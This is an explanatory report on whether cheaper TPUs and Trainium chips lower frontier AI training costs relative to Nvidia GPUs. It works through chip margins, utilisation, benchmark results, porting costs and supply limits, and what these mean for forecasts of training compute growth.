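# What cheaper AI chips mean for frontier training budgets and compute forecasts

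## How chip prices enter the cost of a training run

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Companies that develop large AI models buy or rent accelerators by the tens or hundreds of thousands, both to train models and to run them for users. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own chips, known as custom silicon, called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Trainium respectively. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, with Google second by volume, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development and produces much of the public data on training costs.

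TPUs and Trainium appear to deliver computation more cheaply than Nvidia's GPUs. If they do, a developer can train a larger model for the same money, and forecasts of training compute based on Nvidia's prices may be too low. The size of the error depends partly on the price gap and partly on how much of a developer's spending goes to chips.

### Whose margin the buyer pays

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Much of the difference in their prices therefore comes from the margins that designers add. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs at about 75%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000.

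Google avoids Nvidia's margin on its TPUs but still pays more than production cost. Google designs the high-level architecture, while Broadcom, a large chip designer, handles the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. You et al. estimate Broadcom's margin at around 60%, plausibly 50% to 65%. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. If production costs were equal, Google would pay 37.5% less than a buyer of Nvidia's chips, a much smaller saving than Nvidia's 75% margin might suggest. For the seventh-generation TPU, You et al. estimate that Broadcom spends about $5,000 per chip and Google pays about $12,000, although one research firm put the price at $8,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

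Amazon has brought more of the work in-house. It owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less on Trainium than Broadcom does on the TPU. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that sells its cost models to investors and suppliers, a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's H100, which has about one and a half times the computing rate, sells for over $20,000.

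All of these are procurement costs, meaning what Google or Amazon pays its manufacturing partners. An AI developer that rents the chips, as Anthropic does from both companies, pays the price the owner sets, and the owner may keep some of the saving from cheaper chips.

### The formula

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Every accelerator has an advertised peak rate, such as 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 with 16-bit numbers. No training run sustains its chips' peak rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that a run turns into useful computation. Multiplying the peak rate by MFU and running time gives the run's effective FLOP, or total useful computation.

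The last input is the hourly cost of running one chip. This is the rental price for a renter and the total cost of ownership (TCO) for an owner. TCO includes the chip purchase, servers, networking, building, power and financing, so it is much higher than the price of the chip. Epoch AI says its estimates of chip production cost exclude networking, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building, land and operating overhead.

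Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine these terms as follows:

cost of run = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × hourly cost of one chip

The bracket is the useful work one chip does in an hour, so the division gives the number of chip-hours. Each term moves the bill in its own way:

- **Total FLOP.** The bill rises in proportion. A run twice as large costs twice as much.
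- **Peak FLOP/s.** Doubling it halves the bill, as long as the comparison holds the number format fixed. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so setting one chip's 8-bit peak against another's 16-bit peak creates a twofold advantage out of nothing.
- **MFU.** It has the same leverage as the peak rate, but it depends on software and engineering as well as on the chip. Suppose a chip is 30% cheaper by the hour, but a developer reaches 25% MFU on it instead of 35%. The saving on the run is then only about 2%.
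- **Hourly cost.** The bill falls in proportion, and this is where a discount on custom silicon comes in.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% MFU, an H100 does about 1.07 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour, so a run of this size needs about 470 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, those would cost about $940 million.

The inputs to such a calculation are uncertain. Denain and Wu use an MFU of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and lower values for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. They price a GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. For ordinary training, these ranges make the highest cost estimate nearly five times the lowest, so even a halving of chip prices would be hard to detect in an outsider's estimate of any single run.

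### Epoch AI's 2024 study

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used historical hardware prices to estimate training costs in three ways. It collected 142 prices from 2015 to 2023, comprising 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental rates, and matched them to 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release.

The preferred method in "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" starts from the purchase price of chips, servers and network. It charges a training run for the value this hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. The hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, in line with improvements in price-performance (computing speed per dollar of chip price). The paper estimates that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the final training run, which produced the released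 model, accounts for only $40 million, including energy.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, and the authors expect it to overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or have private deals. The third method, which they applied to only four models, adds the cost of compute for experiments and the pay of research staff.

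Google had never sold a TPU, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost. For a low estimate, they scaled the H100's manufacturing cost to each TPU's performance and date. For a high estimate, they used the price of a comparable GPU. These came to about $2,200 and $12,100 for the fourth-generation TPU, with a geometric mean of about $5,200. The same method gave roughly $5,000 for every TPU generation they looked at. The later estimate by You and colleagues for the fourth-generation chip is $3,400, with a range of $2,700 to $4,500, so the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues probably overstated Google's own cost for its training runs.

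By the preferred method, the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised the growth rate to about 3x. That also cut the sample from 41 models to 22, so the higher figure is imprecise, but the treatment of custom chips clearly affected the estimated trend even then.

The study forecast that training costs would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, based on growth of 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. With a month to go, public estimates are below that. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the costliest run in Epoch AI's model database as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Ten times $40 million is $400 million, while the 2.4x trend would have reached about $740 million by that month. The database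 has cost estimates for only some models, though, so it may be missing a more expensive run. Estimates also depend on the method used. The $940 million in the Grok 4 example above is at rental prices, and the cost to an owner could easily be half that. Epoch AI has not concluded that growth is slowing, and its *Trends in AI* now puts the growth of training costs at 3.5x a year.

### How the discount gets diluted

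The hardware for a training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributes 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff (including their equity) and 2–6% to energy.

The percentage saved on the total cost is the discount multiplied by the share of the total it applies to. If compute is 60% of the total, halving its cost cuts the total by 30%. At the low and high ends of the hardware range, the cut would be about 24% and 34%.

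Even this assumes that the whole cost of compute halves, but a cheaper chip doesn't by itself make the rest of the server, the network or the electricity cheaper. In the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, accelerators made up on average 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final run, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Halving only the chip price would therefore cut that cost by 22%, and a development budget that is 60% compute by about 13%. Comparisons of total cost of ownership (TCO) are more informative than comparisons of chip prices because they include these other costs.

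Compute might have become a larger part of the bill since 2024, which would weaken the dilution. Company accounts seem to support this at first sight. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 costs of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and its figures for Anthropic put compute at 70% of all spending. But these accounts include the cost of serving users, which the 2024 study left out. Removing it gives a fairer comparison:

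| Company and period | Compute as a share of all costs | Research compute as a share of costs, without serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 70% | 59% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 57% | 51% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 62% | 60% |

The right-hand figures all fall within the 2024 range for hardware. They may be a little low, since the remaining costs include marketing and administration as well as research staff. The Anthropic figures also rest on press reports of the company's projections. Still, the figures show no clear rise, and neither do Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026. Compute made up about 57% of its costs that quarter, based on the spending reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) and the revenue and loss reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).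 A compute share of 60% remains a reasonable working figure.

### The final run and the rest of the research budget

Forecasts of training compute usually cover the final training run, but most research compute (all compute used for experiments, data generation and training) goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released.

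The $5 billion for research compute and the $500 million for final training runs are both rough estimates. The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and it includes a guess that OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over two years. For GPT-4.5, the largest item in the $500 million, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives a bit under $400 million. With every input at its upper end, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research total. Final runs were therefore very likely a minority of the spending, though their exact share is uncertain.

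Final training runs also account for a minority of research compute spending at smaller laboratories. When MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research compute, which Denain and Wu compared with the estimated cost of the models each had released. Final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single model, Hailuo 02. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of effective FLOP than of spending.

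The 2024 study assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The later figures imply ratios of about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since a company's yearly research budget also pays for future models and for ones it never releases.

In 2024, OpenAI rented nearly all its compute, so halving the hourly price would have saved it about $250 million on final runs and $2.25 billion on the rest of its research compute. A laboratory could spend that larger sum on a bigger final run or on more experiments. A larger research budget doesn't necessarily lead to a bigger final run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

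## Estimates and tests of the cost gap

The halved prices in the examples above were illustrative. The most detailed public estimate of the actual cost gap is in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. SemiAnalysis published few of the inputs to this estimate and has been making the case for TPUs since 2023.

### The November 2025 cost model

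Patel and colleagues compare Ironwood with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, two Blackwell versions that come in racks of 72 GPUs. They estimate that for Google, the TCO of an Ironwood chip is about 44% lower than that of a GB200. The difference in chip margins alone would make it 37.5% lower. They attribute the larger gap to Broadcom earning its high margin on the TPU itself, while Nvidia earns one on the whole system, including processors, switches, network cards and cables.

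Outside customers also pay Google's margin, but Patel and colleagues estimate that these customers' hourly cost can still be up to 30% below the GB200's and 41% below the GB300's. They think Anthropic pays Google about $1.60 per chip-hour to rent Ironwood. That is at the low end of the prices they heard, so most other customers probably save less.

These are costs per hour, but developers care about cost per effective FLOP. Patel and colleagues assume that Anthropic and Google can reach 40% MFU on Ironwood, compared with 30% on a GB300. With those rates, the saving grows to 52% for Anthropic and 62% for Google.

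A run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, can illustrate the separate effects of hourly price and utilization. If Ironwood's $1.60 an hour is 41% below the cost of a GB300, the GB300 costs about $2.71 an hour. Peak 8-bit performance is about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the GB300 and 4.6 × 10^15 for Ironwood. At 30% MFU, the GB300 does 5.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP an hour, so the run takes 185 million chip-hours. At 40% MFU, Ironwood needs 151 million chip-hours.

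| Chip and buyer | Cost per chip-hour | MFU | Cost of the run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $2.71 | 30% | $500 million | |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | 40% | $240 million | 52% |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic | $1.60 | 30% | $320 million | 36% |
| Ironwood, owned by Google | $1.25 | 40% | $190 million | 62% |
| Ironwood, owned by Google | $1.25 | 30% | $250 million | 50% |

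At equal MFU, Anthropic saves $180 million, or 36%. The other $80 million in savings comes from assuming that Anthropic uses TPUs more efficiently than a typical developer uses GPUs.

The same arithmetic gives the MFU at which Ironwood's cost advantage disappears. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would break even with a GB300 at 19% MFU on Ironwood, and Google at 15%. (The $1.25 in the table is the hourly cost implied by this 15%.) So Ironwood can be much cheaper even for a developer that uses it somewhat inefficiently.

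### The assumption about utilisation

The 40% for Ironwood is a judgement about what Anthropic and Google can achieve, and the 30% for Nvidia's chips is a rule of thumb for training. Neither comes from measuring a particular run. Denain and Wu's range for ordinary training, 15% to 35%, includes the 30% but not the 40%.

The main argument for a gap is that Nvidia's advertised peaks are less realistic than Google's. A GPU adjusts its clock speed to its power draw and temperature, and Nvidia calculates the peak from the highest clock speed the chip can reach, even if it can hold that speed only briefly. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's previous generation reached about 80% of its peak in tests designed to maximise throughput, and Blackwell reached between 70% and 80%. Google used TPUs mostly for its own work, so it had less reason to inflate their specifications.

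This could account for the whole difference. Suppose Blackwell can sustain 75% of its advertised peak and Ironwood can sustain all of its peak. Two equally well-engineered runs would then show 30% MFU on Blackwell and 40% on Ironwood. But if Ironwood can sustain only 90% of its peak, its MFU would be 36%, and Anthropic's saving would drop from 52% to about 47%. Google also has more reason to advertise high peaks than it used to, because it now sells TPUs to outsiders.

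The second argument is that Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who can write low-level code for the TPU. That is a reason to expect good results from Anthropic, but not from TPU customers in general, who don't have Google's internal tools. It also isn't obviously an advantage of the chip, since engineers that good would presumably raise MFU on GPUs too.

For a forecast, the saving at equal MFU seems the better starting point, with some upward adjustment for Nvidia's generous peaks.

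### What the inference tests measured

In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published tests of Ironwood on InferenceX, its open-source benchmark for inference (running a finished model for users). *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model, in 8-bit precision (FP8), with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The same chips processed the prompts and generated the answers, which is called aggregated serving.

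At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, about 19% less than on the B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on the B300 ($0.276). Ironwood was usually slower than the Nvidia chips, so the saving came from its lower hourly cost. Only the speeds were measured, and the hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis' own model.

Ironwood's lead varied a lot with the setting. At 20 tokens a second per user, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

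Nvidia also won in two more important cases:

- **4-bit precision (FP4).** Blackwell can do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers and Ironwood can't do so natively. Using FP4 put Nvidia ahead, at some loss in the quality of the model's answers.
- **GB300 racks with disaggregated serving.** Here separate groups of chips read prompts and generate answers. A GB300 rack set up this way had an advantage of about 30% per dollar over Ironwood at medium response times. Ironwood was still using aggregated serving, because Google's version of the technique for outside customers wasn't ready. This comparison also used Google's internal cost for Ironwood, so a customer would have fared worse.

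Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results for four models on AgentX, a newer test that replays the long sessions of coding agents. On Qwen3.5, where Ironwood now had disaggregated serving, it beat the GB300 at every speed when both used FP8 and roughly matched a GB300 using FP4. On GLM-5.2, it delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, but Nvidia's chips still won with FP4. On the other two models, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, Ironwood was competitive but had no clear lead over the GB300.

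Nvidia responded to the Qwen3.5 result with a newly tuned GB300 submission in FP4. SemiAnalysis calculated that it was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood across most of the range. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work. Both sides are still tuning their software quickly, so any ranking may soon change.

None of these results gives the cost of a training run. When a model generates text, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026, Epoch AI) includes memory and communication between chips alongside FLOP/s. Training uses much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so a 34% saving per token doesn't translate into a 34% saving on a training run, and the tests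 can't show whether 40% MFU is realistic.

They are more relevant to text generation in reinforcement learning. They also provide some evidence that engineers outside Google can use TPUs well, though Google's staff did much of the tuning.

### Hourly costs a year later

The 2026 reports also contain newer hourly costs, which change the comparison. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (July 2026) put an owner's cost at $2.36 per GPU-hour for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. The November 2025 figures imply $2.71 and about $2.29.

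For Ironwood, SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* gives $1.03 an hour as Google's own cost. It also reports Ironwood's lead over the B200 on both bases: 76.7% more tokens per dollar at Google's cost, and 50.4% at the cost to a laboratory that buys the chips. The ratio between the two implies that a buyer's cost is about $1.21 an hour. With these figures, and the $1.60 rental price from 2025, the savings on a training run at equal MFU are as follows:

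| Ironwood at | Saving against GB200 | Saving against GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 (rented, 2025 price) | 5% | 26% |
| $1.21 (bought) | 29% | 44% |
| $1.03 (Google's own cost) | 39% | 53% |

The top row probably makes TPUs look too expensive. It compares the price of renting TPUs, which includes Google's profit, with the cost of owning Nvidia's hardware, and the rental price may have fallen since 2025. Even so, the choice of Nvidia chip clearly matters as much as the choice of buyer. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 and is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, but a comparison of peak 8-bit speeds reflects neither advantage. For 8-bit training, TPUs compare less favorably with the GB200 than with the GB300, and the headline savings of 52% and 62% are both relative to the GB300.

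### Training benchmarks and newer chips

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. Google used to take little part, and in the 5.0 round it entered one test, image generation, with Ironwood's predecessor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. Google published ten results for the 6.1 round in November 2026, using a mixture of Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs (Google, 2026).

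Nvidia (2026) reported that its systems had the fastest time on all seven tests in that round. But the entry with the most chips often has the fastest time, and Nvidia's record for training DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, used 10,240 GPUs. Adding chips also makes each one less productive. In the June round, Wccftech listed a DeepSeek-V3 time of 3.09 minutes for 4,096 GB300s and 2.02 minutes for 8,192. The larger cluster was faster but used 31% more chip-hours, so the fastest times are a poor guide to cost.

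The results are more useful for comparing Nvidia's generations at the same scale. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, and the GB300 took 8.03 minutes. Ibarra and colleagues estimated in July that Vera Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour, about one and a half times as much as a GB300. The test run would cost about $250 on Vera Rubin and $320 on the GB300, a saving of 22%. On the other six tests Vera Rubin was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, so its cost ranges from 5% lower to 8% higher. The reinforcement learning test was at the low end of that range.

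DeepSeek-V3 is the closest of the seven to the main stage of frontier training. If its 22% saving carried over, the 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $340 million on Vera Rubin, down from $440 million on the GB300 at 2026 costs. At equal MFU, the run would cost about $320 million on Ironwood at the 2025 rental price, or $240 million if the laboratory bought the chips. Vera Rubin would remove most of the saving from renting Ironwood instead of using the GB300, but only about half of the saving from buying it.

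Training in FP4 could change the cost ranking again. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times faster than the GB200 at the same scale in the June round, and Wccftech attributes the gain to Nvidia's 4-bit format. If a frontier developer got the same speed-up on a real run, the GB300's bill would fall from $440 million to about $270 million, and Vera Rubin's to about $210 million. Ironwood would then be the more expensive choice for any outside customer. This is close to a best case for Nvidia, because the tests last minutes and a developer would have to trust 4-bit arithmetic throughout a run lasting months.

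Ironwood is also no longer Google's newest design. In September, Ibarra and colleagues described the eighth generation, which Google has split into TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. They expect TPU 8i, which adds native FP4, to compete with Vera Rubin. For training, TPU 8t would have to cut the cost per effective FLOP by about as much as Vera Rubin does to keep Google's present lead. It may well do so, but Ironwood's results are weak evidence either way.

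### Trainium

The evidence on Amazon's chips concerns chip prices and inference more than training. At the prices given earlier, Amazon pays about 70% less for Trainium2 chips than for H100s with the same total peak computation. Accelerators made up 44% of the cost of a final training run in Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, so a 70% cut in their price would reduce the run's cost by about 31%. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because Trainium2 is slower and the same work would need more chips, servers and network links.

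Trainium3 has stronger results, though only for inference. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that it delivered more per dollar on AgentX than every other chip except Vera Rubin, at every speed tested. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) puts its lead over the GB300 at up to 2.28 times and notes that the results are a preview. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, which closely resembles a coding agent's workload but is quite unlike a training run. Amazon submitted the results, and SemiAnalysis again supplied the costs.

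### The cost of moving software

The hourly costs don't include the work of adapting software when a developer switches from GPUs. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that works best on Nvidia's chips. Google built the TPU's software around its own framework, JAX, and for years gave PyTorch much weaker support. Some teams at Meta used TPUs through PyTorch from 2020 to 2023, but according to Patel and colleagues the practice never spread and Meta cancelled the contracts. As of late 2025, Google also kept the TPU's compiler and the code for its largest training clusters closed, so customers had trouble finding out why a program failed.

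Google has since developed TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs use a TPU as an ordinary device. This removes some of the work of moving to TPUs, but developers still have to tune the most demanding parts of a model for the chip. Ibarra and colleagues report that Qwen3.5, the first model on the new system, took hundreds of engineering hours. They expect a model whose dimensions suit the TPU to take weeks, while others need new low-level code to match a GPU.

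Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 by 256 and fills any unused space with zeros, so a model's dimensions affect how much of the chip's capacity it can use. Many models use blocks of 128 in their attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. This limits the main attention calculations to 50% of the matrix unit's capacity, and blocks of 64 limit them to 25%. A laboratory can design its next model around the TPU, but one that moves an existing GPU design to it may lose some of the MFU that the saving depends on.

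Porting is largely a fixed cost, so its importance depends on how much compute a developer buys. Suppose it takes 100 engineers a year, at $1 million each. A laboratory with OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget of $5 billion would save about $1.3 billion a year at a 26% discount, and porting would cost 8% of that. A company that spends $100 million a year on compute would save $26 million, and porting would cost nearly four times that.

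Smaller customers may not get the discount. A 2025 benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the sixth-generation TPU gave five times worse performance per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs for inference. The benchmark used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour and serving software that had been out for only a couple of months. Patel and colleagues object that no major customer pays near that price. The objection is fair for Anthropic, but a company with no bargaining power may pay much closer to the list price.

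## What a cheaper chip changes in a compute forecast

Porting costs and list prices affect what a single company saves, but a forecast of training compute depends on how much computation the whole industry gets per dollar and how fast that amount is growing.

### The price-performance trend

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers sales of 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips that sell widely count for more. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as sales shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating the 49% rate therefore assumes that new chip generations will keep bringing gains as large as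 Blackwell's.

In the fourth quarter of 2025 the chips compared as follows:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |
| All others | 2.42 | $9.0 billion |
| Average, weighted by spending | 2.32 | $60.1 billion |

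At face value, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e, Ironwood's predecessor, bought 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. That is a 60% discount, but it overstates the TPU's advantage because Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips and only the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's. The prices also cover only the chip or module, so by Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, a 60% cut in chip prices would lower the cost of a training run by only about 27%. The performance figures are advertised peaks, not rates achieved in training.

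The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the GB300's score seems to reflect its faster 4-bit arithmetic, which favours Nvidia. For 8-bit training, the GB300 would score about 1.6.

The 49% trend already includes some of the gain from custom chips. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e had no sales in 2023 but made up almost 9% of spending in the second quarter of 2025. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures without these two chips lowers it to about 40% a year, even though the data still include other TPU generations. A forecaster who starts from 49% and then adds a discount for TPUs counts part of that gain twice.

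### How much of the growth comes from hardware

According to Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026, training compute for frontier language models is growing 5x a year, training costs 3.5x and price-performance 1.49x. Compute equals spending times compute per dollar, so the growth rates for cost and price-performance should multiply to the growth rate for compute. Their product, 3.5 × 1.49, is about 5.2, close to the reported 5x.

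Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the growth can be divided into shares. The logarithm of 1.49 is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, so better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending accounts for the rest. The hardware share would range from 19% to 31% across the confidence interval.

The close match is partly luck. The 5x trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, and chips sold in one quarter may not be used to train a model until several quarters later.

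Some of the extra spending also pays for longer runs rather than bigger clusters. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and expects it to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because chips and algorithms keep improving, so a run past a certain length does worse than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. In the simplest model, the longest worthwhile run in years is 1 ÷ (ln h + ln a), where h and a are the yearly improvement factors for hardware and algorithms. With Epoch AI's older hardware figure of 1.35x and 3x for algorithms, the limit is 8.6 months. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49x, it is 8.0 months.

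If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. In a little over two years, that slowdown would cancel a one-time doubling of compute from cheaper chips.

### One-off gains and faster growth

If a laboratory moves its training to chips that cut the cost of a run by 52%, the saving SemiAnalysis estimated for Anthropic on Ironwood, the same budget buys about 2.1 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.48). Frontier training compute, growing at 5x a year, increases by that much in about 5.5 months. The laboratory therefore reaches each later level of compute about 5.5 months sooner, but its compute grows at the same rate as before.

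Smaller discounts are worth less time:

| Discount | Compute for the same budget | Time gained at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 2.1 months |
| 36% | 1.56x | 3.3 months |
| 52% | 2.08x | 5.5 months |

The 36% saving is SemiAnalysis' figure for Anthropic at equal MFU. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) infers from reported contract costs that compute without Nvidia's chips might be at most 25% cheaper, all else equal. These savings apply only to a developer that is switching from Nvidia's chips. Google has trained on TPUs for years, so the costs of its past models already include the discount.

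Training compute would grow faster only if the gap kept widening. If TPUs improved 10% a year faster than the 1.49x trend, a laboratory that used only TPUs could grow its training compute 5.5x a year instead of 5x. There is little sign of this. On Epoch AI's measure, the TPU v6e offered 6.3 times as much compute per dollar as the H100 in the third quarter of 2024, when the H100 was still Nvidia's main product. By the end of 2025, it offered only 2.5 times as much as the GB300. On the same scale, Ironwood would score about 5.0, below the v6e, at the $12,000 that You and colleagues think Google pays. At the lower estimate of $8,000 it would score 7.6, so it is unclear whether TPUs' own compute per dollar is rising or falling.

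A shift in the whole industry's purchases would also have a one-time effect. Suppose buyers had moved 20% of all chip spending in late 2025, about $12 billion, from the GB300 to the TPU v6e. Average price-performance would have risen about 30%, from 2.32 to 3.03. Once the new share settled, growth would have returned to its old rate. At 5x a year, a 30% gain equals two months of growth.

That calculation uses the favorable procurement prices. The same shift would add only 7% to 23% with the savings of 26% to 53% that SemiAnalysis' 2026 costs imply at equal MFU. The calculation also assumes that Google could have obtained enough chips to raise its TPU v6e spending to more than eight times the actual level.

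### Whether lower prices lead to more compute

Cheaper chips could speed up scaling because each dollar buys more compute and because competition pushes down Nvidia's prices, which helps even developers that use no TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before it deployed any TPUs.

The counterargument is that factory capacity limits the number of chips, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon depend largely on the same factories. If so, a lower price mostly moves profit from one firm to another.

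The evidence for a shared limit has become stronger since 2025. That year, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity (packaging joins the logic chip to its memory), but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that logic was less of a constraint because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for it.

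In 2026 the main accelerator families, including Ironwood, Trainium3 and Vera Rubin, converged on TSMC's 3-nanometre N3 process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few non-AI customers to outbid. It described packaging as tight but easing. High-bandwidth memory was short because it needs about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, which had become about as profitable to make.

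Power is also a shared input, but TSMC's customers seem to worry about it less than about chip supply. Early in 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, relayed a customer's view that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). In June he said that demand had outstripped what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October he still called the gap large and couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). New factories will take a while, with TSMC's second Arizona plant due in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional N3 plant in Taiwan due in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*).

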